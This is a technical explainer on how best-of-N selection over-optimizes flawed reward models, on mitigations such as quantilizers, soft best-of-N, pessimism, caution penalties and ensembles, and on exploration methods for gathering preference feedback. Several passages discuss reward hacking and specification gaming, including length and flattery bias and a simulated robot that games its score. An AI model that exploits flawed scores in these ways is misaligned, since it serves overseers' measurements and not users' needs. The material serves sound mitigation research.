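To show that regret can grow this way, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with only three answers. An ordinary answer has a true reward of 0 and the best answer has a true reward of 1. A flawed answer has the highest score, and the base model writes it with probability $1/(2N)$. For N = 16 and $\delta = 0.05$, the flawed answer has a score of 1, a true reward of 0.80 and a base probability of 1 in 32. A sample of 16 candidates includes it 40% of the time, and best-of-16 then always returns it. The average loss in true reward is therefore at least 0.08, while the $\delta\sqrt N$ term is 0.20. As N increases, the construction makes the flawed answer rarer and worse, and the loss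 grows in proportion to $\delta\sqrt N$ until it reaches a ceiling set by the range of rewards.

A developer could respond by keeping N small, but on other problems a small N misses good answers too often. In another of their constructions, the base model gives a series of answers with probabilities of 75%, 19%, 4.7% and so on, each a quarter of the one before. The better policy multiplies these probabilities by factors that make them 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. If this pattern runs for twelve answers before the factors level off, the average factor is only 5 but the largest is 4,096. The better policy returns something beyond the fifth answer 3.1% of the time. Sixteen candidates from the base model contain such an answer at most 1.6% of the time, so if only those rare answers are good, every selection rule returns a good answer at least 1.6 percentage points less often than the better policy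 does. With N candidates, this gap is of the order of $1/N$.

Raising N shrinks the $1/N$ loss but increases the possible $\delta\sqrt N$ loss. The two are equal when N is $\delta^{-2/3}$, where each is $\delta^{2/3}$. With $\delta = 0.001$, that means 100 candidates and a loss of about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best regret that any rule can guarantee is about $\delta\sqrt{\bar C}$, or roughly 0.002 when $\bar C$ is 5, and Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate rule that achieves it up to a constant. The relative gap widens as the reward model improves, because cutting $\delta$ eightfold reduces the best possible guarantee eightfold but the best-of-N guarantee only about fourfold.

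The theorem shows that for every N there is some problem on which best-of-N loses about $\delta^{2/3}$ or more. The problem may differ for each N, so the theorem does not give a single problem on which every N does this badly. It does imply that no rule that sets N from coverage and average error alone can reach the best achievable regret on all problems. A developer who could measure the true reward of answers to the prompt at hand might still find a good N, but would then have little need for a reward model.

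The stronger guarantee for uniform coverage still holds, because this gap opens only when the largest factor is far above the average.

### Random error and systematic bias

Huang and colleagues' bounds hold for errors of any origin, but what a developer can do about an error depends on its source. Random errors come from chance in the training data, such as which people rated a pair, whether they were paying attention, and which pairs the developer collected. A second reward model trained on a new set of human choices would make different random errors. Rerunning the same model on the same answer usually gives the same score, so it does not help detect these errors.

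Averaging scores from several reward models helps. Suppose nine new reward models, with independent errors as large as the original's, score reply B. The standard error of their average is 0.10 instead of 0.30. If the average is still 0.80, the shrunk estimate from those nine scores is 0.71, which puts B ahead of A. Given the prior, an average near 0.56 is more likely, because the luck in B's original score would not carry over to the new ones.

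More votes make the estimated scores more precise but don't remove systematic bias. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters prefer the longer one 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts that preference into a score gap of 1. After 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is about 1, with a standard error of 0.23. After 10,000, the gap is still about 1, but the standard error has fallen to 0.02. If raters also liked flattery, a reply that praised the user's faulty formula would get a higher score, and more votes wouldn't correct it.

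Shrinkage cannot fix a systematic error such as a bonus for length, and it corrects the score less as votes accumulate. Suppose 0.25 of answer B's score of 0.80 is a length bonus, so its true reward is 0.55. With enough votes to bring the standard error down to 0.03, the shrunk estimate is still 0.79, because shrinkage assumes that the standard error captures everything that could be wrong with the score.

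As titotal notes, the optimizer's curse applies to errors from bad assumptions as well as to random ones. A bias toward length or flattery affects the ranking because candidates differ in both, whereas an equal bonus for every candidate would cancel out. Drawing more candidates gives best-of-N more long or flattering answers to choose from. In Huang and colleagues' bound, the mean squared error $\delta^2$ includes the squared bias as well as the random variation, so more votes from the same raters can't reduce $\delta$ below the size of the bias. If that minimum is 0.05, the $\delta\sqrt N$ term at N = 16 is at least 0.20, however many comparisons the developer buys.

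Whether a rater's preference counts as bias depends on what the developer wants the score to measure. Raters' enjoyment of a longer answer is part of the true reward if the aim is answers that people enjoy reading, but not if the aim is a correct spreadsheet total. For the spreadsheet, the developer needs a test that does not depend on raters' preferences, such as entering the suggested formula and checking the total.

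## Selection rules that discount doubtful scores

Best-of-N picks reply B in the spreadsheet example because it ranks replies by score without allowing for errors in the scores. Researchers have proposed several rules that use the same base model and reward model but give high scores less weight. Some choose at random among the better candidates, so that one overrated answer is not chosen every time. Others lower the scores of answers that the reward model is likely to score inaccurately.

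Suppose the base model also writes two weaker replies, D (a link to the help pages) and E (a vague apology). The table shows how often each rule would return each of the five replies.

| Reply | Score | Best-of-N | Random pick from top 40% | Soft best-of-N | Inference-time pessimism | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (long, unusual answer) | 0.80 | 100% | 50% | 64% | 40% | 0% |
| A (standard fix) | 0.70 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 30% | 100% |
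| C (clarifying question) | 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 20% | 0% |
| D (link to help pages) | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| E (vague apology) | 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Soft best-of-N has a temperature of 0.1 here, and inference-time pessimism has $\beta = 0.2$. Caution subtracts 0.30 from B's score because B is unfamiliar, and 0.05 from the score of each of the other answers. Caution is the only rule in the table that uses anything besides the scores, so the other rules would return B just as often if its score were reliable.

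### Picking at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented the method of picking at random from the top-scoring options in 2016 and called it a quantilizer. Choosing the highest-scoring plan is dangerous if the score leaves out something that matters. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

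A quantilizer ranks everything the base model might write by score and keeps the top fraction $q$. It then samples one of the kept answers in proportion to its probability under the base model. With $q = 1$ it is the same as the base model, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it approaches always returning the highest-scoring answer.

Every kept answer becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. Let $c(y)$ be the harm in answer $y$ that the score misses, and suppose it is never negative. Then the expected harm under the quantilizer $Q_q$ is

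$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q_q}[c(y)] = \sum_y Q_q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y P_1(y)\,c(y).$$

If the base model's answers do one dollar of hidden harm on average, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does at most ten dollars of harm on average, however bad the scores are. This is the N-fold bound with $1/q$ in place of N, but $1/q$ doesn't grow when the developer draws more candidates. This quantilizer would raise the worthless answer's share in the last section from 1% to only 10%, whereas best-of-100 raised it to 63%.

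The same cap applies to good answers. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and the reward model is perfect, best-of-500 solves it 99% of the time and the quantilizer only 10%. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly expects general limits on optimization to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict a system's planning everywhere.

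The bound also fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Even if the hidden harms and benefits of the base model's answers cancel out on average, the top fraction could contain all of the harms and none of the benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if the score can underestimate answers without limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and copying the base distribution is the safest choice. A developer can avoid this problem by letting $c(y)$ count only overestimates, but then has to know how large those are on average, without letting underestimates offset them.

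Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored for leaning forward. A reinforcement learning system trained on that score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers learned by imitating the top-scoring fraction of recorded human attempts, and they beat the score-maximizing systems in all three tasks. But a quantilizer clearly beat a system that imitated all the recordings only in the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than that system in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

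Quantilizers need a base distribution that is already fairly safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. If the base distribution is a language model, the developer can at least inspect its answers. But if one in ten of those answers contains dangerous advice, the bound for $q = 0.1$ allows the quantilizer to give dangerous advice every time.

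Sriraman and Block reach almost the same rule through their work on win rate. Their variant draws N candidates, keeps the top N/M by score and returns one of those at random. This makes it a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$ that estimates the cut-off from the sample. If N is at most M, the rule keeps only one candidate and is ordinary best-of-N.

The variant's advantage appears when N is large. In the earlier win-rate example, the bound on the regret of best-of-200 was 21 percentage points. For the variant with M = 10, which picks at random from the top 20 of 200 candidates, a similar calculation gives a bound of 2.5 points. Adding candidates only lowers this bound, toward 2 points. However, Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice when nobody needs protection against a large N.

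### Soft best-of-N and HedgeTune

A quantilizer treats all the answers above its cut-off alike. Soft best-of-N still favours higher scores within the sample. It draws N candidates and returns candidate $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/T}},$$

where $r_i$ is its score and $T$ is the temperature. B's lead over A is 0.1, which equals the temperature in the table, so B is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as A. A very low temperature gives plain best-of-N, and a very high one makes all the candidates equally likely, which is the same as using the base model without selection.

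The rule depends only on the gaps between scores, so it can use Bradley–Terry scores, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature. As N grows, the rule approaches the exponential policy described earlier, so a fixed low temperature gives little protection when N is very large.

According to Aminian and colleagues, this smoothing reduces overoptimization most when the reward model is poor. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) illustrated overoptimization with 60,000 answers to one prompt. They altered the scores so that, among the top-scoring answers, a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N with the best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N with roughly 50 or more candidates.

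Their algorithm HedgeTune finds that temperature and can also choose N for plain best-of-N. It relies on a theorem about how the average true reward changes as selection gets stronger. For plain best-of-N, the average can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, it has a single peak for HedgeTune to find.

To find the peak, HedgeTune replaces each score with its percentile rank $u$ among the base model's answers and estimates $r^*(u)$, the average true reward at each rank. The best of N draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so setting the derivative of the average true reward with respect to N to zero gives

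$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,\big(1+N\ln u\big)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

Suppose $r^*(u) = u - \tfrac12 u^{50}$. True reward follows rank closely except in the top few per cent, where it falls to 0.5. The equation gives N = 11, with an average true reward of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for a single draw and 0.66 for best-of-100.

With soft best-of-N, the developer should lower the temperature as long as higher-ranked answers, among those the rule returns, still tend to have higher true reward. The developer should stop when score rank and true reward have zero covariance among those answers.

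Khalaf and colleagues also tried this with reward models that they had trained themselves. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement and flipped 25% of its preferences at random to imitate disagreement between raters. Each trained model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell as selection increased, tuning N or the temperature let them stop at the peak. For some reward models, any selection lowered the true reward, so it was best to ignore the scores.

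HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with known true rewards, which may come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every query. It then applies one setting to every prompt, even though the reward model may be reliable on some prompts and poor on others.

### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues think exponential weights favour high scores too strongly, and they use weights that rise in a straight line. Their rule, inference-time pessimism, gives each answer the weight

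$$w(y) = \max\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right),$$

and aims to return each answer $w(y)$ times as often as the base model writes it. The developer chooses $\beta$. The algorithm works out $\lambda$, the normalizing constant, separately for each prompt:

1. Draw N candidates, score them, and find the $\lambda$ that makes their weights average 1.
2. Draw a second batch and go through it in order, accepting each answer with probability $w(y)/M$, where $M$ is the weight that an answer with the highest possible score would have.
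3. Return the first accepted answer. If the whole batch fails, return one more draw from the base model.

Suppose the base model writes only the five spreadsheet replies, each equally often, and scores cannot exceed 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the normalizing constant is 0.4. The weights are then 2 for B, 1.5 for A, 1 for C, 0.5 for D and 0 for E, which average 1 as required. An answer with the maximum score of 1 would have a weight of 3, so the algorithm accepts each reply with probability equal to its weight divided by 3. This is two thirds for B, a half for A, a third for C, a sixth for D and zero for E. On average, it accepts one draw in three. The accepted answers are 40% B, 30% A, 20% C and 10% D, as in the table.

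A smaller $\beta$ makes the rule greedier. At $\beta = 0.1$ it returns B 53% of the time and never returns D, and at 0.02 it always returns B. A very large $\beta$ makes the rule reproduce the base model. $\beta$ limits the weight that any answer can have, and drawing more candidates doesn't raise that limit, so a developer can set N as high as the budget allows.

The straight line comes from maximizing the average score minus $\beta$ times a penalty on the squared weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument in the last section, the average error on returned answers is at most $\delta$ times the root-mean-square weight. The penalty therefore allows for possible errors in the scores, which is why Huang and colleagues call the rule pessimistic. Their regret bound has one term, $\delta^2/\beta$, for trusting the scores too much and another, $\beta\bar C$, for trusting them too little. The two terms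 are equal at $\beta = \delta/\sqrt{\bar C}$, which gives the optimal regret mentioned earlier, but the developer usually knows neither $\delta$ nor $\bar C$.

The table gives results for the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to the base model, with margins of error of about one percentage point.

| Reward model | Inference-time pessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
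|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6% | +4.1% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0% | +12.1% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +12.4% | +13.1% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N did worse than no selection. Pessimism undid this loss but hardly improved on the base model. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N scored slightly higher than pessimism, though within the margin of error. On this evidence, pessimism mainly helps when a bad reward model is combined with a very large N. As in Huang and colleagues' other tables, N was not tuned, which also makes pessimism look better than it is.

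*Best-of-Tails* tries to decide prompt by prompt how greedy to be. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scale the scores so that the maximum is 1 and look at how the top candidates crowd towards it. From the gaps between those scores and 1 they compute a number $\kappa$, which is large when many answers score close to the maximum. Each candidate then gets the weight

$$\left(1+(\alpha-1)\frac{r}{T}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}, \qquad \alpha = 1+\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\kappa_0},$$

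where $\kappa_0$ is a setting. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the weights are nearly exponential, as in soft best-of-N. When it is close to 2, they are nearly a straight line. The idea is that when high scores are rare, the rule has to favour them strongly to return them at all, but when they are common, chasing the very highest one gains little and risks picking an error.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. It reached higher true rewards than inference-time pessimism and avoided the decline that best-of-N showed at large N. However, they write the pessimistic rule with weights proportional to the score, leaving out $\lambda$. This spreads the probability much more evenly across candidates than the rule Huang and colleagues proposed. For the spreadsheet replies, it would return B 27% of the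 time and E 13%, and no setting could make it favor high scores more strongly. If the tests used this formula, the comparison unfairly favored Best-of-Tails.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of $\kappa$ is also noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates. $\kappa$ depends only on the scores, so it cannot distinguish a prompt with many excellent answers from one where the reward model overrates many poor ones.

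### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object that inference-time pessimism treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is and lowers its score accordingly. It then deterministically selects the answer with the highest adjusted score.

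Yu and colleagues measure an answer's unfamiliarity using the reward model's internal activity. When the reward model processes an answer, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. They train a second, smaller network to predict the numbers at one layer, using ordinary answers that the base model wrote to a set of training prompts. This network predicts badly on text unlike its training data, so a large prediction error marks an unfamiliar answer. Training the network requires prompts but no human ratings. Checking an answer takes about as much computation as scoring it.

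Caution uses this kind of prediction error as a penalty, whereas earlier work in reinforcement learning used it as a bonus to reward systems for seeking out unfamiliar situations.

Yu and colleagues trained the second network on GSM8K prompts and tested selection among up to 512 candidates from a small Llama model. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, and BigBench-Hard has difficult reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first at each method's best number of candidates (N) and then at N = 512.

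| Test | Score only | Score and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution beat plain best-of-N even at the N where best-of-N did best, which inference-time pessimism rarely did. Caution also lost only 1.5 points by N = 512, while plain best-of-N lost nearly 8. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar answer did best, which reflects how poor the reward model was on those tests. That model was OASST, which also made Phi-3-Mini worse, and caution should help less with a stronger reward model.

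Two of their examples show what the penalty detects. In one, a long, step-by-step answer to a question about laundry got the arithmetic wrong and left out the marker the instructions required before the final number. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In the other, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. Part of the gain may therefore come from penalizing broken formatting. This is useful in mathematics tests with a fixed format but may help less in conversation, where good answers take many forms.

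How well selection works depends on what the second network predicts and how large it is. When Yu and colleagues had it predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own activity, accuracy at N = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty weight. A larger second network predicted better but made selection worse, because its predictions were also accurate on unfamiliar answers.

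Caution measures how familiar an answer is by comparing it with the base model's outputs, which may differ from the answers raters saw. If the base model often flatters users and the reward model overrates flattery, flattering answers count as familiar and keep their inflated scores.

An earlier way to find doubtful scores is to use an ensemble of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose the five models all give reply A a score of 0.70, but give reply B scores of 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.10. B wins on the average, 0.80, but loses on the lowest score, 0.50.

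In tests with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles of reward models raised the final true reward by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training preferences were wrong. With the wrong preferences, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but the two more conservative ways of combining the scores did not.

However, all five models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random seeds used in training. They would all learn any bias that the raters share, and their agreement would make the wrong score look reliable. Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model does not overrate the answer. Coste and colleagues created the wrong preferences by flipping labels at random, so their noisy test doesn't show how ensembles handle a shared bias.

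### Unusual answers that deserve to win

Caution rejects reply B because it is unfamiliar, but an excellent answer can be unfamiliar too. The next table compares the rules when B is a middling answer that scored high by luck, worth its shrunk estimate of 0.56, and when B is worth 0.80. In both cases, the other replies are worth their shrunk estimates: 0.68 for A, 0.59 for C, 0.50 for D and 0.41 for E.

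| Rule | Average true reward if B is worth 0.56 | Average true reward if B is worth 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Random pick from top 40% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Soft best-of-N | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Inference-time pessimism | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Caution | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Caution loses 0.12 if B is as good as its score suggests and gains 0.12 if B's high score is only luck. It is the right rule if the developer expects replies like B to be worth less than 0.68 on average. That seems likely for spreadsheet help, since most people with a wrong total have a common problem with a standard fix. Familiarity is a much worse guide when the request is for an original poem or a new proof, and the tests of caution used questions with a single correct answer. The objection is therefore a good reason to vary the penalty with the task, but it does little to justify trusting every high score.

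A smaller penalty rejects fewer unusual answers. In the example, B wins if the developer multiplies all the penalties by anything less than 0.4. But on GSM8K, a light penalty barely helped. With a weight of 0.2 on the penalty and 0.8 on the score, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5%, compared with 71.2% with no penalty and 81.0% with the weights reversed. The developer cannot get most of the protection while keeping most of the unusual answers, unless another check, such as running the suggested formula, separates the good ones from the bad.

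### What a developer has to supply

Each rule needs something that best-of-N doesn't.

| Rule | Settings to choose | What a developer may lack | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the top | $q$ or M | A base model with a low enough rate of harm | None |
| Soft best-of-N | Temperature | Scores on a consistent scale | None |
| HedgeTune | None beyond the rule it tunes | Answers with known true rewards | One round of grading |
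| Inference-time pessimism | $\beta$ | A consistent scale and a known maximum score | Possibly a second batch of candidates |
| Best-of-Tails | Temperature, $\kappa_0$ and how many top scores to use | At least 50 candidates and a known maximum score | Almost none |
| Caution | Penalty weight | Access to the reward model's internal layers | Training one small network, and about one more scoring pass |
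| Ensemble | How to combine the scores | The data for training reward models | Several rounds of training, and several scores per answer |

A company that rents a reward model and sees only its scores cannot use caution. The car manufacturer that trains a reward model on drivers' feedback could use it, because it owns the reward model, though not the assistant.

Graded answers are the hardest requirement to avoid. HedgeTune explicitly requires them, but a developer also needs them to choose $q$, $\beta$, a temperature or a penalty weight with any confidence. Getting them is far easier than knowing the true reward of every candidate, because they can come from prompts other than the one being answered. Those prompts must still resemble the ones users will send, since a setting tuned on school mathematics may be badly wrong for spreadsheet questions.

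## The case for trying answers that are not top-ranked

In the spreadsheet example, a cautious policy returns reply A, which is probably the best choice for that user, but then nobody finds out whether reply B works. If a developer retrains the reward model only on feedback about answers users saw, the rule that picks those answers also determines what the reward model can learn.

User feedback on the answers a system shows corrects overrating much better than underrating. If the reward model overrates a kind of answer, the system shows such answers, users react badly, and retraining lowers the scores. But the system rarely shows answers that the model underrates, so it gets little feedback that could raise their scores. The usual remedy is exploration, which means trying an option partly to learn from the result.

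### How an unlucky start becomes permanent

Suppose a help service has two replies to a common message. The standard reply solves the problem for 60% of users and an unusual one for 80%, but the developer doesn't know this. The service shows each reply once, then always shows whichever has the higher success rate so far. Bandit researchers call this rule greedy.

The unusual reply has a 20% chance of failing its first user, and the standard reply has a 60% chance of helping its first user, so both happen 12% of the time. The unusual reply then has an observed success rate of zero. The standard reply has one success, so its observed rate can never fall to zero, and the service never shows the unusual reply again. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) call this the classic example of greedy failure in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. It can happen even when one option is much better than the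 other. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021) calculate in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* that with success rates of 90% and 10%, the greedy rule still gets stuck on the worse option at least 1% of the time.

In bandit problems, researchers add up regret over all the rounds. With two options, the expected total after $T$ users is

$$R_T = \Delta \cdot \mathbb{E}[N(T)],$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in quality and $N(T)$ is the number of users who got the worse reply. Here $\Delta$ is 0.2, and in 12% of cases every user after the first two gets the worse reply. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.024 per user, or 24 unsolved problems after a thousand users and 24,000 after a million. This is linear regret, and it means that the average loss per user never shrinks to zero.

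Better rules keep checking the reply that looks worse, but less and less often, so their regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that this is the best possible rate up to constant factors. Lai and Robbins proved a lower limit on regret for every rule that does reasonably well on all problems of this type, and *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui, 2011) extends their theorem. For the two replies above, the limit is about $1.9 \ln T$, which is 13 after a thousand users and 26 after a million. A rule at that limit would show the worse reply to about 66 of the first thousand users and about 66 of the next 999,000.

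Slivkins and colleagues explain the greedy rule's failure with a "decoy", a mistaken description of the options that is right about the one the system keeps showing. In the example, one decoy is "the standard reply works for 60% of users and the unusual one for 40%". Showing the standard reply to another ten thousand users would confirm the 60% without revealing that the 40% is wrong. Slivkins and colleagues prove that when a decoy exists, a greedy rule that starts with one trial of each option has some chance, possibly tiny, of staying with the decoy forever. Some problems have no decoys, and in those a greedy system can learn enough by itself.

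A chat system uses one reward model to score answers to every prompt. If that model underrates long, unusual answers early on, the system could leave them out of many conversations, even though it rarely shows the same reply to thousands of people.

### Thompson sampling

The simplest way to explore is to pick at random now and then. If the help service gave a random reply to 10% of users, it would eventually find the better one, but 5% of users would keep getting the worse one. That would leave 10,000 more problems unsolved per million users, so regret would still grow linearly.

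Random exploration also tries options that are almost certainly bad. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A greedy rule would keep choosing the first. The third might well be better than the first, and the second has practically no chance of being better, but random exploration tries the two equally often.

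Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, divides the trials more sensibly:

1. For each option, draw one plausible value from the probability distribution that describes what is known about it.
2. Choose the option with the highest draw.
3. Update that option's distribution with the result.

In the example, the rule picks the three options 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. These are also the probabilities that each option is the best, given the results so far. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow, so the rule explores less without a preset schedule.

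In the spreadsheet example, shrinkage left A with an estimate of 0.68 and B with 0.56. The standard deviations that remain are 0.047 for A and 0.134 for B. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that B's draw is higher than A's is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.56-0.68}{\sqrt{0.134^2+0.047^2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.85) \approx 0.20.$$

With reply C included, Thompson sampling returns A 74% of the time, B 19% and C 7%. Suppose it shows B and the feedback is as noisy as the original score. Feedback of 0.80 would raise B's estimate to 0.60 and its chance of beating A to 27%. Feedback of 0.32 would lower them to 0.52 and 11%.

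Trying B is worthwhile only if enough similar messages will follow. Showing B instead of A lowers expected reward by 0.12. If one trial revealed exactly how good B is, the system would gain about 0.014 on each later message of the same kind, because it could switch to B if B turned out to be better. It would recover the loss after nine messages. If feedback were as noisy as the original score, it would take 36 trials to reduce the standard error of the average feedback to 0.05. Those trials would lower total expected reward by 4.3, and the system would need about 380 messages to recover that loss. Thompson sampling would do somewhat better than this fixed plan because it shows B less often once B looks bad. Still, exploration is not worthwhile for a rare question unless the reward model can apply what it learns to other questions.

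Another family of rules ranks options by an upper confidence bound, which is the estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. If the bonus is two standard deviations, B gets 0.83 and A gets 0.77, so the system shows B every time until the uncertainty about B shrinks.

### Choosing pairs for raters

Most feedback on language models comes from comparisons, so a system that explores has to choose two answers at a time. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, pick each option with a separate round of Thompson sampling. Both rounds may pick the same option, and comparing an option with itself provides no information. Wu and Liu allow this for a clear winner, since they want to show good options as often as possible, and use confidence bounds to avoid repeatedly comparing a weaker option with itself. They prove that regret grows logarithmically. For decisions that unfold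 over several steps, Feng and Fu (2025) prove in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* that the regret of a similar method grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, apart from factors that depend on the problem.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) adapts double Thompson sampling to collecting comparisons of language model answers. If the second draw picks the same answer as the first, the method draws again, up to 30 times, and then picks an answer at random if none differs. For the three spreadsheet replies, the rater would compare A with B 73% of the time, A with C 24% and B with C 3%.

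Thompson sampling draws from a range of plausible scores, but an ordinary reward model gives each answer only one score. Dwaracherla and colleagues use an *epistemic neural network*, a network that also represents how uncertain its predictions are. Theirs consists of ten small networks that take the same input from a language model and each output a score. The ten start from different random parameters, and a penalty in training keeps each one close to where it started. Training pulls their scores together on answers like those in the feedback, but the scores can remain far apart on unfamiliar answers. To make one draw, the system picks one of the ten networks at random and uses it to score all the candidates.

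Coste and colleagues used the same kind of disagreement to lower an answer's score, but here it makes the answer more likely to go to a rater. Neither use reveals a bias that all the raters share.

The spread between the networks also distinguishes two reasons for a 50% prediction. If all ten networks predict 50%, raters are probably split and another vote will add little information. If five predict 90% and five predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but a vote would show which five are closer to the truth. *Information-directed* exploration chooses pairs of the second kind. The version that Dwaracherla and colleagues call infomax calculates the probability under each network that a rater prefers one answer to the other, and sends raters the pair for which that probability varies most across the networks.

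Infomax chooses the most informative comparison, whether or not the information helps to find the best answer. If we treat the spreadsheet scores as Bradley–Terry scores, it chooses B and C by a narrow margin, because the two pairs that contain B are almost equally uncertain but B and C are closer in estimated quality. Double Thompson sampling would nearly always include A, the reply that B has to beat.

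### Exploration with a fixed base model

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested four ways of choosing pairs of answers to compare. For each prompt, the language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidates, and the system picked two for a simulated rater. The rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro, chose between them at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. After every 32 choices, the system updated its own reward model but left Gemini Nano unchanged.

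Passive exploration picked two answers at random. Boltzmann exploration favoured high-scoring answers, using the same exponential weights as soft best-of-N. The other two rules were infomax and double Thompson sampling. To compare the rules, the researchers ran plain best-of-100 with each resulting reward model and measured the selected answers' win rate against ordinary answers from Gemini Nano.

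Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many choices to reach the level that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining scores for answers that were already clearly poor. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule tested that used a single score per answer, but it did much worse than double Thompson sampling. Choosing at random among high scorers, as several rules in the previous section do, is therefore a weak substitute for exploration that accounts for uncertainty.

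One prompt illustrates the difference. The simulated rater preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time, but at some points in training the systems using Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling both predicted less than 50%. The double Thompson sampling system's uncertainty range still included values above 50%, and after 40,000 choices its prediction had risen above that level, while the Boltzmann system's prediction never recovered.

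### Exploration while the language model improves

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) let the language model learn as well. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human choices. The study compared four systems.

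| System | Model that writes the answers | Pair that the rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model throughout | Two random answers |
| Periodic | A model retrained from the start after every 25,600 choices | Two random answers |
| Online | The latest model, updated after every 64 choices | Two random answers out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The latest model, updated after every 64 choices | The two answers out of 16 with the most uncertain comparison |

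The information-directed system measures uncertainty with 100 small networks, which add less than 5% to the reward model's parameters. From the 120 possible pairs of 16 answers, the system sends the rater the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the networks. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

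The information-directed system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that the offline system reached with 200,000. Two changes produced this tenfold reduction. The gain from offline to online training comes from continual updating, which lets raters compare answers from the improved model instead of the original one. The gain from online to information-directed training comes from exploration, because the two systems update in nearly the same way and differ mainly in which pair of answers the rater sees. Asghari and colleagues report that both gains are large, so a developer who already updates continually should expect less than a tenfold reduction from adding exploration.

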